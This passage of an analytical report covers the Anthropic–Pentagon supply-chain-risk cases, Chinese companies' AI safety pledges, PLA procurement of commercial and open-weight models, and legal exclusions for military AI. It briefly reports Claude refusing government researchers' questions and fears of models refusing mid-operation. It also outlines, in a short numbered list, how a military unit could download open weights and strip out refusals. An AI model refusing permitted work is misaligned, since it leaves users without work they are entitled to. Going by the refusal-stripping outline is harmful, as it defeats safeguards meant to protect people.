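The evidence of a sabotage risk was also weak. In his assessment, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In court, the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could do this, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

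Lin concluded that the government had lost trust in Anthropic because the company criticised it in public. The Pentagon had used Claude under the same two limits for two years, and had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Nobody in the department raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Michael's assessment listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the factors that had raised the risk. Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against protected speech, and the Fifth Amendment by denying Anthropic the required notice.

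The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin concluded instead that officials were content to make a deal in private after making an example of the company in public. Either reading can explain Michael's email of 4 March, but it is much harder to explain why an official would be close to a deal with a company he had just called an "unacceptable" threat to national security.

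Lin also struck down Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, which the government conceded had no statutory basis. But she rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she confirmed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other

In April a three-judge D.C. Circuit panel refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued. It weighed "the relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

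The government changed its argument before the hearing in May. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* quotes an Anthropic filing that says Hegseth had abandoned his claim of an "operational veto" over deployed models. He now feared that the company would secretly build limits into future models and that the Pentagon's tests might miss them.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that fear as reasonable. They based their decision on the word "manipulate", which they took to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, without implying a bad motive. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions".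 But they wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential military operation would violate Claude's terms.

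The California record makes both incidents look less serious. The agency appears to be the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. If the second incident is the one described in California, an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about a use of Claude, and nobody at Anthropic tried to stop the use. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

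The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It did not require proof that Anthropic was likely to sabotage an operation, and the two incidents would be poor proof of that.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "or otherwise manipulate," which ends a list beginning with sabotage and malicious tampering, should cover only deceptive acts of the same kind. She also argued that the legislative history showed that Congress had "nefarious actors" in mind. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation as soon as it is willing and able to enforce terms that the Pentagon considers too restrictive. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, discusses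 her dissent in its critical analysis, *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

Her objection is serious, because almost every supplier controls how its product works. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of an online software company that cuts off customers who do not pay, which could "deny" the Pentagon a service and so count as a risk. The majority could reply that officials must still show that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a review of each system that used Claude, so these requirements may not restrain officials much.

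The difference in wording explains why the courts disagreed about who is a supply-chain risk, and the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. It does not explain why they disagreed about motive. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the ban. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link, reasoning that Hegseth had acted over a contract term and that the Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy for years.

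Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about whether the lack of advance notice harmed Anthropic. Lin thought notice would have let Anthropic correct the Pentagon's mistaken belief about the company's access to deployed models. The D.C. Circuit held that the lack of notice did no harm, because Anthropic's later response did not change Hegseth's mind.

### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians backed the petition, arguing that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI and conforms with Catholic teaching (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l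 Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with a ruling that gives officials a new ground for excluding domestic suppliers, although the government could argue that few suppliers will have a dispute like this one.

Full-court rehearings are rare, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers one more likely than usual here because of the dissent and the conflict with the California court. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the judges to rehear the case, since the D.C. Circuit has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

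### What the ban cost and whom it covers

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it with concerns about the ban, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. But the largest figures were forecasts, and Lin blocked the measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, within a month of the first announcement. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since its exclusion. The rise weakens the company's claim to have suffered crippling harm, though it may have reflected investors' expectations of its business with other customers.

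The remaining ban is much narrower than the one Trump and Hegseth announced. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the § 3252 designation and the wider orders, and other federal agencies may buy Claude. Under § 4713, contractors may have to stop using Anthropic's products on Pentagon contracts, but not necessarily in the rest of their business. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal news site, they must remove Claude only after a contracting officer gives specific written direction. As of 19 October, the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly, according to Steptoe.

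### Who should limit lawful military uses

The Pentagon's case begins with democratic accountability, since voters elect the president and Congress but not Anthropic's management. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's agenda, and filed a brief for the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit.

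Anthropic answers that it never claimed to control military decisions. Its terms limited the use of one product, and the Pentagon could buy another, as it did when it signed an agreement with OpenAI on the day of the ban. This argument holds as long as the Pentagon has other suppliers. If every company with a leading model banned the same use, their executives would in effect be setting defence policy, and an elected government would have reason to complain. Hegseth did not think he lacked alternatives in February, when he told Amodei that he had many other suppliers.

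The Pentagon also says that an army cannot depend on a tool that may refuse. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas, in the D.C. Circuit, wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". If a model will not answer in the middle of an operation, people could die.

But OpenAI poses the same risk, since it kept full discretion over its own filters and refusals, and the Pentagon accepted its terms. A written ban on two uses is also easier to plan around than an unexpected refusal. The Pentagon has a stronger argument about borderline cases. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. That would be unworkable in a fast operation, though Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had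 sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage limits.

Anthropic's case rests partly on safety. A developer knows from training and testing where its model fails, and it can reasonably refuse to sell the model for a task where failure could kill people. The Pentagon can reply that it tests weapons itself, under Directive 3000.09, and that armies accept risks in war that a company would not. Whether that should reassure a supplier depends on how careful the testing is, and Hegseth had made speed the priority in January.

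Anthropic argues that surveillance law has not caught up with the technology, notably on the bulk data that agencies can buy. The usual objection is that Congress should fill this gap, because if companies fill it, the rules depend on who runs the companies, and another company could just as easily refuse to support a war that most voters favour. According to Lawfare, the government raised a related worry in California about undisclosed guardrails that enforce the company's private view of morality.

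The objection is strong against hidden limits, but Anthropic disclosed the two limits in dispute. Its refusal also leaves Congress free to pass any law it likes. Until Congress acts, though, Anthropic's ban protects people only from surveillance that uses Claude, and the Pentagon can use a different model.

The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, accepting the limits would have restricted it little in practice, and Anthropic risked a great deal of business to rule out uses the Pentagon said it did not intend. Both sides seem to have been thinking about later contracts and more capable models.

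Both courts agree that the Pentagon may stop buying from Anthropic. The remaining dispute is about what else the government may do to a company that refuses. The Pentagon has a good claim to decide which lawful operations it conducts and which tools it buys for them, but a much weaker claim to treat an open refusal as a security threat, particularly after dropping its allegation that Anthropic could interfere with deployed models.

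### What the pressure achieved

The government did not get Anthropic to give up its last two limits, but it got what it wanted from other companies, which agreed to "all lawful uses" or similar wording. Anthropic's refusal may make little difference to the people the limits were meant to protect, since another supplier's model can do the same work.

Before the ultimatum, Anthropic had already agreed in negotiations to drop most of its remaining restrictions on the Pentagon. The clearest evidence of this comes from documents in a lawsuit it filed because the talks failed. These concessions again required no change to the safety framework.

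The Pentagon also kept using Claude after the talks failed, reportedly to identify targets in the war with Iran, which began within days. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the government was still using Claude Gov and working with Anthropic, but considered this work too limited to undermine the case for urgency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer called that view "seemingly" counterfactual.

News reports in April, cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lin found that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. Officials may have considered Mythos too useful for cyber defence to give up, whatever they thought of Anthropic's terms.

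## Chinese pledges and the People's Liberation Army

No branch of the PLA or military research institute signed the AIIA Commitments. Most of what outsiders know about the PLA's use of the signatories' models comes from purchasing notices, patents and academic papers. China has no public record comparable to the emails, risk assessment and two judgments from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

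The PLA's absence is unremarkable, since the pledge was for industry and the Pentagon has not signed a company pledge either. But Chinese military institutes adapt AI models as well as buying them. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reports that researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) have published papers on using DeepSeek's models for command and electronic warfare. DeepSeek promised to test its models before each release or update, but if NUDT trained one further on radar data and gave it to an air defence unit, nobody would have promised to test the modified model.

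### Safety documents from the state laboratories

China's state-backed laboratories have gone further on safety than most of its companies. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework and the results of tests on Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls this work a significant step for a country that had done little on AI deception or AI help with weapons of mass destruction. The framework covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and risks to society as a whole, but has no separate category for military customers.

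The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published the Beijing AI Principles with universities and companies in 2019. The principles warn against a "malicious AI race" but contain no article on military use. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department added the academy to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organisations. According to AI Frontiers, the department generally justifies such listings by citing ties to foreign military activity. The academy also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network that represents China in international discussions of AI safety, so the US government is treating a potential partner in safety talks as a military concern.

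The association's founding document calls for cooperation to stop terrorist organisations misusing AI, and for early-warning thresholds for systems that could cause a catastrophe. AI Frontiers' account of the document does not mention armies. In July 2025 companies renewed the AIIA pledge under the association's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek, the signatory whose models the PLA mentions most often, did not take part in the renewal and has not explained why.

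### Which American listings cite military ties

The Pentagon keeps a second list, of "Chinese military companies", which covers firms that China's armed forces control and firms that contribute to the country's defence industry. At least eleven of the seventeen AIIA signatories, or their parent groups, have appeared on one of the two lists, though the grounds vary considerably.

| Signatory | Listing | Ground the US government gave |
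|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Entity List, 2019; also on the Pentagon's list | Alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran (Entity List) |
| iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii | Entity List, 2019 | Surveillance and repression in Xinjiang |
| 360 Security Technology | Entity List, 2020; also on the Pentagon's list | Obtaining goods for military use (Entity List) |
| Zhipu | Entity List, 2025 | Helping to modernise the PLA through AI research |
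| Tencent | Pentagon's list, 2025 | Status as a "Chinese military company" |
| Alibaba, Baidu | Pentagon's list, 2026 | Affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |

The Pentagon also put the parent groups of both telecoms signatories, China Mobile and China Telecom, on its list of Chinese military companies in 2021. PolicyRisk's *Pentagon Flags Qihoo 360 and UAV Firms as China Military Ties* and Tribune's *United States adds popular Chinese firms to Pentagon's "Chinese military company" list* (2026) show that 360, Huawei and Tencent are on the list too.

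Washington blacklisted iFlytek in 2019 on human rights grounds, not for arming the PLA. The accusation against Zhipu does concern the armed forces. The accusation against Alibaba and Baidu links them to the military less directly. According to WKYU's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese military* (2026), the Pentagon argued that Alibaba strengthens China's defence industry because it is affiliated with the industry ministry, and it said Baidu is affiliated with the same ministry.

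The Pentagon's reasoning has some basis, since the ministry oversees defence manufacturing as well as civilian technology. But almost every large technology company in China deals with the ministry, so affiliation with it is weak evidence that a particular company supplies the army. The ministry also guides the alliance behind the AIIA Commitments, so under a broad definition of affiliation, signing them could itself count as a link to China's defence industry.

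Diplomacy may affect the list as well. The Pentagon posted an update in February 2026, while officials were preparing President Trump's visit to Beijing, and withdrew it the same day. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) found that the June version was almost identical, except that it kept two memory-chip makers the February version had dropped. According to the Department of Defense (2026) notice, the formal basis for listing is the deputy secretary's determination that each company meets the statutory definition.

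The companies reject the label. Ynet's *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties* quotes Alibaba as saying it is not "part of any military-civil fusion strategy", Beijing's policy of drawing civilian technology into defence. Baidu called the suggestion that it is a military company "entirely baseless", and Tencent said it intended to challenge its own listing. Zhipu said in 2025 that the decision against it had no factual basis.

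Alibaba sued in June 2026, arguing that its products are for retail, logistics and business technology, not defence or intelligence. On 26 October a federal judge granted it an injunction, but only against a rule that penalised Pentagon contractors for sharing lobbyists with blacklisted companies. Alibaba remains blacklisted while the case continues, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*.

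The Chinese government says Washington abuses the idea of national security to suppress Chinese firms. Its embassy said that Chinese companies obey the laws of the countries where they do business. Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian promised "necessary measures" to protect the companies. Neither statement addressed whether the PLA uses their products.

### What the PLA has asked to buy

The PLA publishes many of its purchasing notices, partly to attract civilian suppliers that have never worked with it. These notices are the best available evidence of its interest in commercial AI.

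Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology, have used the notices to establish who sells AI to the PLA. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examines 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024. About 1,560 organisations won at least one contract, and 338 won two or more. State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties took eleven of the top fifteen places in the ranking of suppliers. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 repeat winners reported no state ownership, and together these won 764 contracts. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010.

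*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 requests that units issued before awarding contracts, from the same two years. Units asked for software to predict political unrest from news and social media, match intelligence to a target's location, make and detect deepfakes, and control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Few of these tasks require a chatbot, but some requests included DeepSeek's models. Many requests also required bidders to have operated for at least three years. DeepSeek was founded only in 2023, so some units were willing to waive the rule or did not apply it.

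Most of the budgets were small, many deadlines were three to six months away, and none of the requests concerned a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA was experimenting on a large scale and expected many projects to fail. They did not count requests by type, because many were too vague to classify.

Cheung and Lau, writing for Jamestown, found dozens of procurement documents over about six months of 2025 that explicitly called for tools built on DeepSeek. These are a tiny fraction of the PLA's purchasing, since its procurement platform carries around 25,000 notices a day for goods of every kind. In an investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records and found a dozen PLA tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen.

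By 2026 the range of models had widened. In April the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reported requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, all three of which signed the AIIA Commitments. In November two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint report that quotes individual notices. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes five of them:

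- **October 2024:** a unit wanted Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, where staff could adapt them.
- **January 2026:** a unit sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could run Qwen and DeepSeek.
- **May 2026:** a request for comments named DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax. All had to work on an internal network with no internet connection, for writing software and building AI agents.
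- **2 July 2026:** a notice called for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist clinical decisions.
- **10 July 2026:** a notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

Four of the five developers signed the AIIA Commitments; Moonshot is not among the first seventeen signatories. The pledge lists healthcare among the fields for testing, which would be relevant to the medical notice, but it lists nothing that resembles the cyber range.

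The committees also reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau's work is thought to include electronic eavesdropping and cyber espionage. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the bureau and the company, and they did not say what anyone discussed. This allegation is more serious than the tenders because it concerns the developer itself, but it is harder to check. The report has a classified annex. Both committee chairmen are Republicans who want tighter limits on Chinese models.

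### What a tender proves

A tender is good evidence that a unit wanted something. The DeepSeek notice for the cyber range shows that someone in the PLA thought a commercial language model might be useful for training hackers. It does not show that a supplier delivered a system, that the system worked, or that anyone used it outside an exercise. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. An award notice also shows that the unit chose a supplier, but there is usually no public record of what happened next.

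A tender is also not evidence that the model's developer took part. Cheung and Lau found that private firms, rather than state-owned ones, won most of the contracts for tools built on DeepSeek. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells servers with Huawei's AI chips. Another integrator, DataExa, launched a military language model called Tianji in 2023 for tasks such as mission planning and force allocation. China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, a newsletter article, reports that customers can connect Tianji to DeepSeek. Neither firm is among the AIIA's first signatories, so the companies that turn a civilian model into a military product have often made no pledge.

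Patents and papers are weaker evidence of use, but they show intended purposes more clearly. Beihang University filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to deal with small, slow, low-flying targets. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim and warned that a patent does not necessarily mean the technology works. Academics and contractors also have an incentive to describe their work as useful to the PLA.

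Experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy wrote that DeepSeek's R1 was too large for small autonomous platforms, and that the more compact V3 sometimes gave unstable answers, including assigning targets too aggressively. Defence research institutes noted delays that varied unpredictably and tests too small to be statistically convincing. Such specific criticism suggests that people have run the models on military problems and measured the results, and that parts of the PLA were not ready to depend on them in 2025.

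The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA had "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work. The Emerging Technology Observatory goes further, concluding that the PLA "is actively adopting" commercial language models. "Adopting" is too strong, because the evidence consists of requests. Probasco and colleagues, whose work comes from the same research centre, say the notices they studied do not show whether anything went into service.

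Outsiders also have trouble checking the research, because the notices in the *Wish List* study are no longer online and the study omits references to individual documents because of their sensitivity. *Wish List* used an OpenAI model to translate the notices and extract details, then checked the Chinese originals of those it analysed. Public notices may exaggerate the PLA's success with commercial models, and may also miss its most important uses of them, since the most sensitive purchases are presumably classified.

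Chinese defence researchers have also used American models. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Military Times, July 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber unit, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise sensitive military source code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside PLA networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media. Anthropic says it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China.

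Beijing rejects the wider American charge that Chinese firms improperly copy American models by training on their answers. It accuses Washington of AI "hegemonism" and says American companies do the same.

### Published weights and the licences that come with them

The Pentagon needed Anthropic's agreement to put Claude on a classified network. A PLA unit that wants DeepSeek needs much less:

1. The unit, or a contractor, downloads the model's weights, which DeepSeek publishes for anyone.
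2. It installs them on its own servers, on a network with no outside connection.
3. It trains the model further on military documents if the original answers are not good enough, and removes refusals that get in the way.

DeepSeek receives no payment or notice and cannot see the questions that officers ask. American businesses use Chinese models in the same way. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States for customer support, and told the House investigators that it had not paid or signed a commercial agreement with any Chinese developer. So Alibaba's statement that it does no defence work could be true even if a PLA command system runs on Qwen.

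Developers can still restrict the use of their model weights through a licence, and two AIIA signatories, DeepSeek and Zhipu, once used theirs to forbid military use. The licence for DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, forbade using the model "for military use in any way". A month later, DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows any use as long as the copyright notice is kept. Zhipu's 2023 licence for ChatGLM-6B barred "commercial, military, or illegal purposes", but the company released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence in July 2025. Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which also does not restrict what the models are used for.

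DeepSeek dropped its ban on military use within weeks of signing the AIIA Commitments, which did not require such a ban. OpenAI had deleted its ban on "military and warfare" a year earlier, also without changing a safety pledge. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek or Zhipu made the change for the PLA. Both companies were competing for users, and developers and businesses prefer licences that don't need legal review.

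The old bans may not have stopped anybody. If the October 2024 notice concerned one of the GLM models that anyone could download, Zhipu's public licence at the time probably ruled out the PLA's intended use. In that case, the unit either had unpublished permission or did not think it needed any. Meta's policy for Llama also bans military use, but Chinese researchers adapted the model for military and security work anyway, as the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* describes. Still, a ban showed outsiders what the developer wanted and gave a cautious contractor a reason to ask first.

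Chinese AI licences are becoming stricter about commercial use. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China (2026) note that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The committees do not mention a comparable condition for armed forces.

Releasing model weights openly also complicates the safety pledges. According to the joint report, an American developer found in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits by itself, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Users can remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Zhipu has still not published the risk thresholds it promised in Seoul. In the AIIA Commitments,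 it promised "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", which lets Zhipu decide what is appropriate. The PLA's cyber units can get such a model the day it is released, as can everyone else, including their opponents.

### Where the civilian AI rules stop

China regulates generative AI more heavily than the United States does, and its companies are subject to binding rules as well as their own pledges. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. Providers must use lawful training data, prevent banned content and label what their systems generate. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm.

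The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so the measures do not cover a chatbot on a PLA intranet. The exclusion would also cover a bank's internal assistant, and the drafters probably had businesses in mind rather than the army.

China's Legislation Law gives the Central Military Commission the power to make regulations for the armed forces. Civilian laws often explicitly leave military matters to the Commission. The Data Security Law of 2021, for example, has it write the rules for protecting military data. The Cyberspace Administration enforces the generative AI measures against companies such as Alibaba, but not inside the PLA.

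This resembles the American arrangement, in which the Pentagon writes its own directives on AI, but outsiders can see more of the American system. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is public, and auditors who report to Congress have published criticism of how officials follow the department's AI principles. The Commission publishes much less, and no independent body audits it in public.

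### The National Intelligence Law

Open weights give the PLA only what a company has already released. If a military agency wanted an unreleased model, help from the company's engineers or data about its users, it would need the company to cooperate. American officials argue that Chinese companies would have to comply, usually citing the National Intelligence Law of 2017.

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law obliges all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies, including those of the military, state security and police, request such help. A PLA cyber-espionage bureau could therefore invoke the law, but a PLA logistics department could not use it to get cheaper software.

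Under the American reading, these articles let the intelligence services ask any Chinese company for anything, and the company must comply and keep the request secret. A safety pledge would then offer little protection against a state request, whatever the company's managers intended.

Huawei and the Chinese government read the law more narrowly. In 2018 Huawei gave American regulators an opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, which concluded that the law does not let agencies force a manufacturer to plant back doors in its equipment. The Foreign Ministry cites Article 8, under which intelligence work must respect human rights and the lawful interests of organisations. The penalties also support the narrower reading, since the law punishes people who obstruct intelligence work with up to 15 days' detention or with prosecution, but sets no specific penalty for a company that simply declines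 to help.

A third view is that the text hardly matters, because the authorities have other ways to make a company cooperate. In November 2020, for example, regulators halted the stock market flotation of Ant Group, one of the AIIA signatories, two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech shortly before. The authorities cited changes in regulation, but many observers saw a punishment. Ant restructured its business, although no intelligence law was involved.

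The narrow reading is closer to the law's wording, but a company relying on it would need a court willing to enforce the limits in Article 8 against a security agency, and no Chinese company is publicly known to have tried this. The flaw in the American reading is that a duty to help if asked does not show that an agency has asked, so the law is not evidence that DeepSeek or Alibaba has worked for the PLA.

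American law can also compel companies to help the government. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government can secretly direct American communications companies to hand over foreigners' messages. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Chinese officials have reason to see American complaints about China's intelligence law as selective. But American companies can challenge the government in court, as Anthropic has done.

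### Silence, exception and pressure in China

Pledges that don't mention military use have much the same effect in China and the United States, but exceptions take different forms. An exception from Anthropic or OpenAI is a contract with one customer, which the company can in principle end. DeepSeek's MIT licence gives the same permission to everybody and cannot be withdrawn from copies already downloaded. It also leaves no contract for a journalist to obtain or a senator to request. This difference depends more on business model than on country, because Nvidia and Meta also publish weights. However, American companies have mostly kept the weights of their most capable systems private, while the leading Chinese companies have mostly published theirs.

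The State Department ignores this distinction when it says that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek has not answered Reuters' questions about this, and the published notices show only that military units want its models. Showing willing support would require evidence of dealings between the company and the PLA, such as engineers on site or a custom version. The closest public evidence of this kind is the House committees' account of visits to Zhipu, a different company.

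Pressure is the route outsiders know least about. A Chinese agency would have little reason to act as publicly as the American government did against Anthropic, since Article 7 already requires the company to keep quiet and private pressure is easier.

### Whether a Chinese company has refused

None of the seventeen signatories appears to have publicly refused the PLA anything. Alibaba and Baidu deny that they are military companies, but this does not commit them to refusing military work, and they made the denials to an American audience to escape an American penalty. Tencent's position is similar. These companies do have reasons to keep their distance from the PLA. Alibaba, for example, trades on the New York Stock Exchange and sells cloud services abroad, and it would lose customers if it became known as a defence supplier. Some of the companies may have turned down military work for this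 reason.

If a Chinese company refused an intelligence request, outsiders would probably not hear about it. A company that announced its refusal could be breaking the duty of secrecy, and it would embarrass an authority that controls its licences. Refusals have been kept secret in the United States too. Yahoo challenged a surveillance order in a secret court in 2007, lost, and could not tell its users. The public learned only in 2013 that Yahoo was the company involved. That case became public through a court and a press for which China has no close equivalent. The lack of any known Chinese refusal is therefore weak evidence that no company has refused.

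The clearest public promise by a Chinese technology firm against military use comes from outside the AI pledges. In October 2022 the robot maker Unitree joined Boston Dynamics and four other companies in an open letter promising not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. The letter made an exception, saying the signatories took no issue with existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. State media have since released images of the PLA using armed Unitree robot dogs in military drills. The PLA could have bought the robots from a shop and mounted the guns itself, so the images do not prove that Unitree broke its promise. Unitree did not respond when Reuters asked about its work with the PLA.

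## Rules and promises that cover governments' own use of AI

Company pledges do not restrain the armies and agencies that use the models, so a foreign government has to look for limits that states have accepted themselves. These appear in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and in laws, presidential orders and declarations between governments. They differ in whom they bind, how easily a government can drop them, and how much outsiders can check.

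### Exclusions in European and American law

The European Union's AI Act is binding law enforced by regulators, but *Article 2* currently excludes AI systems that are sold, put into service or used "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national ...". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers private contractors as well as armies. According to *Recital 24*, the legal reason is that national security and most defence policy are the member states' responsibility.

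The exclusion depends on how a system is used. If a French company sells the same document-search system to a hospital and to the French army, the Act covers the hospital's use but not the army's. If a system is not sold or run in the EU, the Act also excludes military use of its output there. A US command in Stuttgart could therefore use a model on American servers to draft its plans without coming under the Act.

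The exclusion refers to "AI systems" and does not mention the underlying models, for which the Act has separate duties. The same article's exclusion for scientific research refers to "AI systems or AI models", which suggests the drafters knew the difference. A company that sells a general-purpose model across Europe therefore probably keeps its duties when a defence ministry also buys it. Its duties are less clear if the ministry is the only customer, because the Act also leaves member states' powers over national security untouched.

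The scope of the exclusion may also change. According to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, the exclusion fits poorly with earlier EU case law, and national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. For example, a police unit that uses face recognition to find a terrorist suspect could claim its work falls under either.

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has a treaty on AI that makes coverage of national security optional and excludes defence. A state "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that they comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. A government could still choose to apply the treaty to its intelligence services. It has no such choice for its army, because "matters relating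 to national defence do not fall within the scope". The European Commission (2025) traces the defence exclusion to the Council's founding statute, which keeps defence out of all its work.

The national security exclusion also covers private firms that act for the state, according to Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), which criticises the treaty's scope as unclear. The United States signed the treaty in September 2024, but the treaty does not bind a state until it ratifies. China did not help draft it and could join only if the existing parties unanimously agreed to invite it.

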